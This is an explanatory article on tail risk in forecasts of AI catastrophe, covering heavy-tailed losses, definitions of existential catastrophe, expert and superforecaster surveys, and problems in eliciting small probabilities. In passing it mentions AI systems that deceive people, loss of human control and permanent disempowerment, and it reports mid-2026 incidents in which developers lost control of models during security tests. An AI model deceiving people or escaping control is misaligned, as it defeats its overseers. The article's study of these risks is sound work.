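# Tail risk in forecasts of AI catastrophe: estimating it, deciding on it and explaining it

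## What tail risk means

Tail risk is the chance of a loss far larger than the typical one, together with the size of that loss. The name comes from statistics. A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome, and its tail covers the rare, extreme ones. Insurers, banks and climate economists have long dealt with tail risk. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence now do too, because some of them think AI could cause harm up to and including human extinction. An outcome that bad can outweigh all the others in a calculation of expected harm, even if its probability is a few per cent or less.

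Writers usually call such a harm an AI catastrophe, but they differ widely on how severe it must be. Some include a software failure that costs tens of billions of dollars, while others mean only the end of humanity.

### A town with fires and a flood

An imaginary town of 1,000 houses stands beside a river. In most years, no houses burn. In some years fire destroys one house, in a bad year two, and about once in 500 years a flood destroys the whole town.

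| Houses lost in a year | Probability | Probability of losing at least this many | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 40.2% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0 |

The first two columns are the probability distribution. The last column multiplies each loss by its probability, and its sum is the expected harm, 2.5 houses a year. This is a long-run average, so no actual year will match it. The flood has a probability of one in 500 but accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 houses, or 80 per cent of the expected harm.

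The third column is an exceedance curve in table form, which gives the probability of a loss at least as large as each size listed. The town has roughly a one in ten chance of losing two houses or more, and a one in 500 chance of losing more than two, which only a flood would cause. The average alone doesn't show this. A town that lost two or three houses to fire every year could also average 2.5, but it would need a fire engine rather than the levee this town needs.

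People who judge this risk from experience are likely to underestimate it, because the town has about a 90 per cent chance of going 50 years without a flood. A clerk who averaged the losses over such a period would get about half a house a year, a fifth of the true figure.

The rarest event does not always contribute most to the expected loss, though. A tail dominates that sum when losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, works through a similar table for hurricanes. A Category 5 storm, the strongest kind, has a probability of 3 in 1,000 a year and does 15 million in damage. It accounts for 45,000 of an expected annual loss of 278,000, about 16 per cent. A Category 2 storm accounts for twice as much, because it is ten times as likely and does a fifth of the damage. If the Category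 5 storm did ten times the damage, its share would rise to about two thirds.

### Thin and heavy tails

Whether losses grow that fast depends on the quantity being measured. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very rare, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, the most likely split is that one has almost all of it and the other has about a thousand dollars.

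Height is thin-tailed, meaning that extremes become rare so quickly that no single person can noticeably shift the average of a large group. Wealth and the death tolls of epidemics and wars are heavy-tailed. Their extremes become rarer so slowly that they can account for much or most of the average.

| Quantity | An unremarkable case | An extreme case | Extreme ÷ unremarkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height | about 1.7 m | 2.72 m (the tallest man on record) | 1.6 |
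| Deaths in a major epidemic | 76,000 (the median) | 137.5 million (the level that one in a hundred exceeds) | about 1,800 |
| Casualties in a war | 4,100 (Sicilian Vespers, 1282–1302) | 73 million (Second World War) | about 18,000 |

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 outbreaks since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000, but the average death toll is 4.9 million because a few plagues killed far more. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts since AD 1 and also finds a very heavy tail.

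Ancient death tolls are unreliable, as both papers acknowledge. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, 13 million dead, could be ten times too high. To test how much such errors matter, the two researchers redrew each war's toll at random from between its lowest and highest estimates, and the tail stayed heavy. The broad pattern therefore seems reliable despite the uncertainty in individual tolls.

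Deaths so far are therefore a poor way to rank dangers of different kinds. Cirillo and Taleb single out comparisons of pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders. An epidemic can kill a hundred times as many people next year as it did this year, but road accidents will not. Even so, no war or disease can kill more people than are alive, and reaching that limit would mean extinction.

### From a large accident to an existential catastrophe

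"Catastrophe" covers events that differ in size by a factor of thousands, with large accidents at the lower end. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI systems that act on their own, separates "normal" catastrophes from larger, "societal-scale" ones at 50 billion dollars of losses. It counts the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars, as normal. It compares societal-scale catastrophes to events such as the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States about 20 trillion dollars.

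Covid was a global catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but it never threatened human extinction. Studies of AI risk often define a global catastrophe by the share of the world's population killed, but the threshold varies.

Extinction is simpler to define: no humans are left alive. It is hard to show that AI could cause it, because populations are scattered and live in different conditions, and some people adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case for extinction must explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence of severe disruption is not enough to explain this.

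An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that leave survivors, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki add permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have permanently lost any real say over where civilisation goes. Greaves also notes that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* might not count as an existential catastrophe if intelligent, sentient successors replaced humans and flourished, a case most forecasts ignore.

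Confusing these grades can cause large numerical errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and thinks one in twenty such disasters would kill everyone. Her probability of extinction by that route is 0.5 per cent. A journalist who reports her 10 per cent as the chance of extinction overstates it twentyfold. If he reports her 0.5 per cent as the chance of existential catastrophe, he probably understates it, because disempowerment can happen without mass death. The harms also differ in size. With about eight billion people alive, a disaster that meets her threshold kills at least 800 million, while extinction kills all eight billion, not counting people who would have been born later.

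### Probabilities for things that have never happened

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the probability that it will has to be estimated without the kind of record of past cases that actuaries use to price fire insurance.

A model can sometimes give the probability of an event that no human has ever seen. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth from what they know about asteroid orbits and how often large asteroids have hit it before. Without a good model, a person can still state a subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly they believe that something will happen. Someone who gives an outcome a probability of 5 per cent thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

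In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme global warming. He started from 22 scientific studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, averaged their upper ends, and allowed for greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release. He arrived at about a 1 per cent chance of eventual warming above 20°C, but called his figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He explained that observations constrain the middle of a distribution fairly well but the tail hardly at all. Estimates further into the tail therefore depend more on the modeller's initial assumptions.

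Models of AI catastrophe are less developed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with hazards for which geophysical or ecological models already yield statistical predictions, and repeats a complaint that machine learning has no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore subjective estimates or the result of multiplying several subjective estimates together.

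P(doom) is an informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI ends in extinction or a comparable disaster. The term leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare two people's estimates, including the exact outcome, the time period and any assumptions. Two researchers could both report a p(doom) of 10 per cent when one means human extinction by 2100 and the other means a permanent loss of human control at any date, assuming somebody builds AI far more capable than people.

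Subjective probabilities aren't arbitrary, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Existential catastrophe, as usually defined, includes extinction, so a person who gives extinction the higher probability has made a mistake, and anyone can point it out without knowing anything about AI.

### How the idea reached AI

The theory began with insurers' fear of bankruptcy, a problem that the actuary Filip Lundberg worked on early in the twentieth century and Harald Cramér formalized in the 1930s. In Taleb's account of their work, an insurer that faces heavy-tailed losses is more likely to go bankrupt from one extreme event than from a series of bad ones. Pooling protects an insurer against a thousand separate house fires, but not against a flood that damages all the houses at once.

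Finance has its own measures of tail risk. *Value at risk* is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. It marks where the tail begins, but it is the same whether the losses beyond that point are unpleasant or ruinous. *Expected shortfall*, the average of the losses beyond that point, was meant to account for their size.

Nick Bostrom and Richard Posner then applied this way of thinking to the end of civilisation. Bostrom, a philosopher, introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, which moved attention from the number of dead to whether humanity could ever recover. In 2004 Posner, an American judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which covered asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle all four.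 Posner also wrote about dangerous AI at some length. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, suggests that he came to the subject independently of Bostrom. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) later defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, one of the approaches that Greaves compares.

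Weitzman took his definition of a catastrophe from Posner and brought heavy tails into climate economics. He argued that the worst outcomes, however unlikely, could decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus (2010), in a draft reply, stressed that the strongest form of this argument holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman listed half a dozen or so other possible catastrophes near the end of his paper that might deserve the same treatment, including "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change was more pressing than any of them.

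AI researchers and insurers have since taken up the idea. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9 per cent success rate, excellent in most of the field, can hide a disaster in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Trout and colleagues have some early evidence that the average and the tail can move in opposite directions. They estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the worst cases went from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the extremes. This forecast rests on a handful of cases and a noisy index, because nobody yet has the loss records needed to settle the question.

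### From a number to a decision

Using a probability of AI catastrophe takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. An analyst has to get an estimate from a panel of experts or a model, then test it, because people are bad at telling one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected harm, which the analyst can use to work out what a given cut in the risk is worth. Someone then has to decide whether a very small probability should count in full, and what rules to set when informed people cannot agree on the probability. Someone also has to explain the result to people who never work with probabilities.

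Tails dominate the sums in the town example but not in the hurricane table, so we have to work out from the numbers whether they do for AI. Whether an AI catastrophe is a tail event at all is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. Posner's definition of a catastrophe requires a very low probability. Many forecasters no longer think the probability of an AI catastrophe is low, and if they are right, it is no longer a tail event.

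The other question is whether tails dominate decisions. Weitzman complained in 2009 that few climate analyses formally treated extreme damage, and that most of those few cut off the worst part of the tail. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion.

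## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

Anyone asking people for a probability of AI catastrophe must first decide what counts as a catastrophe, by what date it must happen, what to assume about the years in between, and whom to ask. Each choice can change the answer severalfold. In the early summer of 2026, one panel of experts answering a single questionnaire gave probabilities from 0.08 per cent to 62 per cent, which were consistent because they answered different questions.

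*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters questions about AI. Superforecasters are people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Wave 9 of the panel ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute reports each group's median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

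### What counts as a catastrophe

The institute asked about two AI disasters of very different size. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Experts put the probability at 62 per cent and superforecasters at 70 per cent, but the public put it at only 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. None of these requires superhuman AI, and an airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system could qualify.

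In the larger disaster, more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people today, dies within five years. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. That probability is between 12 and 62 times lower than for a disaster with 50 deaths, but the death toll is 16 million times higher. The comparison is loose, because an event can count as the smaller disaster through financial damage alone. Even so, the losses grow much faster than their probabilities shrink, which is also why the flood outweighed the fires in the imaginary town.

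In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months making forecasts, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1 per cent probability to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 12 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI by the same year, the medians were 0.38 and 3 per cent. At face value, both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

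*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider definition. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which they answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they gave probabilities for different levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things that have no price, such as democratic norms.

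The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive people, mount cyberattacks or help develop weapons, a 21.5 per cent chance, plus or minus about five percentage points. These probabilities are averages across the panel.

The money threshold partly explains why a headline about 18 potential catastrophes sounds far more alarming than LEAP's 1 to 5 per cent. The threshold of $100 billion is about a two-hundredth of what Covid-19 cost the United States, and the institute used the same sum for its *smaller* event. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their definition may not match in severity. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.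 They also warn that experts may have had different harms in mind when they rated the same risk.

A reader also can't add the 24 probabilities together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon falls under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If the 24 risks were independent, it would be close to 90 per cent or higher. What the panel believed lies somewhere in that range, and the individual ratings can't narrow it.

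Other surveys combine extinction with outcomes that people survive. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its *FAQ* on the survey explains that the group wanted to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, even if people were still alive. The *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the resulting probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

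### By what date

A later deadline can't lower a probability, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. In LEAP's slow-progress case, experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. The last figure is 25 times the first, although the wording, the people and the assumptions are the same for all three dates.

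The institute also asked when the smaller event would happen, assuming it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 per cent chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62 per cent chance that it happens at all gives roughly 31 per cent by 2035 and 15 per cent by 2031, though multiplying medians is only approximate. A minister planning over five years and an insurer planning over twenty-five could therefore quote very different probabilities from the same forecast.

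People don't always adjust for the date as they should. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of three versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment:

| What the question asked about | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 5% |
| Future AI advances | within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | none | 10% |

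Removing the deadline made no difference to the median. Perhaps the researchers thought that almost all the danger lies in the next century, which would be a reasonable view. The third version got twice the probability, even though it asked only about losing control of AI. That is just one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual made this mistake, because each researcher saw only one version. But the group gave a higher number to a more vivid, specific story, which is a reason not to rely on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

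AI Impacts concludes only that the median researcher sees at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that experts' predictions often change with the wording of the question.

### On what assumptions

Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is really about how quickly AI will improve. LEAP separates the two questions by asking people to suppose a particular rate of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity were:

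| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for the two later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the increase arises because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

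Each of these six numbers is conditional on a rate of progress, so a reader who wants an overall probability has to weight the two cases. Someone who accepts the medians, ignores intermediate rates of progress and gives rapid progress a one in four chance would get 4 per cent by 2100 (a quarter of 10, plus three quarters of 2). Giving rapid progress a three in four chance would raise that to 8 per cent. Quoting the 10 per cent on its own treats rapid progress as certain.

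Saeri and colleagues varied a different assumption, about what people do to address the risks. When they asked the experts to suppose that organisations adopt "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, extreme concentration of power and environmental harm. But all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. We can't tell from the averages whether the experts thought practical safeguards would achieve only a limited amount or were reluctant to write down very small numbers.

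Forecasters also have to judge whether AI would have caused a catastrophe. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two thirds. Assuming slow progress, it was about 30 per cent.

Some of the experts who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus that caused a pandemic, the first group would presumably call it an AI catastrophe, while the second might call it bioterrorism. Respondents could interpret the question differently because the institute refers to both catastrophes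 "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related" ones.

### Who answers

The 2022 tournament gives the clearest evidence that the choice of respondents matters, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap barely narrowed after months of argument in which participants were rewarded for persuading the other side. Individuals differed far more than the two medians did. With seven answers of zero excluded, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

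In LEAP, however, superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, so they are not simply more relaxed about AI. A plausible reading is that they expect AI to cause serious accidents, as most powerful technologies have, but doubt that it will do something without precedent. Their record supports the first belief better than the second, since they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two. The tournament also finished before the release of ChatGPT, so citing 0.38 per cent as what superforecasters think today assumes that four years of AI progress have not changed their estimate.

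People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit for leaders in that field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their average was 34 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so these figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Several people added that they meant disempowerment more than death, and one put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent.

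People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster if they consider the risk negligible, so the median estimate among people who work on preventing AI catastrophe is almost certain to be high. They may still be right, since they have presumably thought about the question for longer than almost anybody else. Cancer specialists also decided that cancer was important, and that doesn't discredit their judgment about it. But the median among people working on prevention can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

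For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be more likely to respond. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

Critics think the questions themselves deter people from responding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read them and declined to take part. AI Impacts replies that 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people in the sample, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

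That reply doesn't address the 85 per cent who never answered any of the survey. AI Impacts has a better argument about them. Respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about it, and their median was also 5 per cent.

This is good evidence that the headline figure did not come from a group of people deeply worried about AI. But it also means that people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, so five per cent may be what a well-educated person writes when asked about a disaster that seems unlikely but not absurd. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and describes its results as "coming soon", so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

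In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reject asking researchers for a probability. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In June and July 2024 the team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who wrote an answer, 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The team sees this as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give to extinction.

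The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because one measured researchers' worries and the other their probability estimates. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening now. The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent) were separate categories, though many people who estimate p(doom) would count them as part of the same fear. Adding all four gives at most about 10 per cent, since one answer could fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues have shown that extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers, but they didn't ask how likely researchers think it is, so we can't conclude that most consider it very unlikely.

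The rival teams also dispute each other's samples. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4 per cent. Both figures are arithmetically correct. About 7.6 per cent of the authors started the survey, 5.3 per cent finished it, and 4.3 per cent remained after the team removed those who had not ticked the consent box. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate than any of these. Only a small minority of the people approached responded to either survey.

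Researchers might disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed about 110 AI professionals, most of them recruited from people who had published at a leading conference. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned tended to know least about the basic concepts of AI safety. Learning about the risk may make people take it seriously, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

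National security specialists are a useful comparison, because few of them built their careers on AI risk. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. The median was therefore presumably below 5 per cent. LEAP's experts gave a 5 per cent chance to a disaster some 80 times as deadly by the same date, but their forecast assumed rapid progress.

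Although the specialists gave lower probabilities, 61 per cent of them placed the risk at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of continued American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample gave a probability below 5 per cent and still placed the risk at or above their limit. The specialists answered before a series of incidents in mid-2026 in which developers lost control of advanced models during security tests.

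In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy and doesn't translate into a probability, because people can want a change of course over a risk that they put at a few per cent, as the security specialists show.

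### The estimates side by side

The figures below are medians unless the table gives another measure.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline and assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), May–June 2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100; slow progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
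| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same | 2030, 2050, 2100; rapid progress | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same death toll, any cause | 2100; rapid progress | 15% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm | Late 2030; no new safeguards | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (average); at least 10% for each of 18 risks |
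| Institute for Security and Technology, 100+ security specialists, published September 2026 | AI catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents gave 5% or more |
| 59 leaders in existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None, or within 100 years | 5% (10% when the question specified loss of control) |
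| 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, experts 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |

Hardly any two studies asked the same kind of respondents about the same outcome and deadline, so most differences between rows have several possible causes. The closest match is between the 2022 tournament and LEAP, which both asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The estimates were 12 per cent in 2022 and 2 to 10 per cent in 2026. The panels differ, and the later one had to make assumptions that the earlier one didn't, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

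### Whether 10 per cent is still a tail

Whether a 10 per cent chance counts as a tail risk depends on the period it covers. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance by 2100 would be about 0.14 per cent a year, or one in 700. The flood in the imaginary town had a yearly chance of one in 500, or about 14 per cent over the same 75 years. By that standard, even LEAP's rapid-progress figure describes a tail event. The experts' medians imply a somewhat uneven risk, though, of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

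The comparison with a flood is imperfect because a town faces a new chance of flooding every year and can estimate it from the river's history. The chance of an AI catastrophe may depend much more on one unknown fact, such as whether people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The danger might be slight for centuries if they can, but extreme within a few years of building such machines if they can't. Someone who says 10 per cent on these grounds is expressing uncertainty about that fact, so dividing the figure by 75 years wouldn't give a useful estimate of the risk in any one year.

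Some of the larger probabilities in the table aren't tail risks on any reading. LEAP puts the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage at 62 per cent, which is more likely than not, and the Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent covers only five years. Those events are serious, but many would be closer in size to a large industrial accident than to the end of civilisation. In 2022, superforecasters gave extinction a 0.38 per cent chance, which is plainly a tail risk, as is the 2 per cent that LEAP's experts gave to a catastrophe with slow progress.

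The summit attendees' estimate is the hardest to describe as a tail risk. Their outcome is as extreme as any in the table, but their estimate of 25 per cent is the same as the chance of tossing two heads in a row. Nine of the 59 expect the outcome, putting its probability at 70 per cent or more.

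## Testing whether a small probability can be trusted

An error of one percentage point hardly matters in a forecast of 50 per cent, but it can turn a true probability of 0.1 per cent into 1.1 per cent, eleven times the correct figure. Many estimates of extinction from AI are low enough for such an error to change any calculation that uses them. Before using one, an analyst can check whether people give the same number when the question is asked in another form, and whether their past forecasts are evidence of how accurate they are at such small probabilities. The analyst also needs to know how much the result depends on the method of averaging, and to allow for the possibility that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

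### How the question is asked

The Forecasting Research Institute tested wording in a public survey that it ran alongside its 2022 tournament. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the survey. Among several hundred respondents, the median probability was 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

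The institute then gave the same people a list of eight or ten events of known probability, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. Their median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. Their median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

This design introduced examples and an odds format at the same time. The examples may have pulled people towards very small numbers, since people often answer near a figure they have just seen. The odds format alone may have had the same effect, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in weather forecasts. Being asked for the same probability again may also have suggested to some people that their first answer was too high. To separate the effects of the examples and the format, researchers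 could randomly assign new people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. They could also replace lightning strikes with more common dangers, such as car accidents.

In one variation, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggested that they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may just be trying to say the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, the number depends largely on what the researchers put at the bottom of the list.

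So we have no more reason to think the public really believes one in 30 million than 2 per cent. People who write "2 per cent" may only mean that something is unlikely, and some would write a much larger number to mean the same thing. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

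When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities, and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. It could still matter, because even an effect a thousand times weaker would cut the experts' 3 per cent estimate for extinction from AI to 0.005 per cent.

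Researchers can test which format works best by asking questions with known answers. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. Karger warned that such examples may not help on average. A larger experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had only a few hundred participants at that point, but its early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

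The institute had announced this line of research a year earlier in Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Its plans included checking whether good forecasters contradict themselves when comparing very small probabilities, and testing them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest fixing the probability and asking forecasters for the size of the harm, for example the number of deaths that has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being exceeded. Answers for several probabilities give points on an exceedance curve. The paper also suggests breaking an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps, so that forecasters don't have to estimate a tiny probability directly.

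Breaking the question into parts may introduce its own error. People judge an outcome less likely once they have seen the probability of each path to it. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) traced much of this drop to a few people who gave extremely low answers. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, official guidelines for structured expert elicitation also differ on answer formats. Some recommend asking for frequencies and advise against asking for probabilities, while others allow both. Frequencies suit recurring events such as disease better than extinction, which can happen only once.

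For now, a survey can ask half its panel to answer in percentages and the other half in odds, then publish both medians. If the medians differ by a factor of a thousand, neither is reliable enough to use in calculating expected deaths among eight billion people.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, for that forecast. One who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

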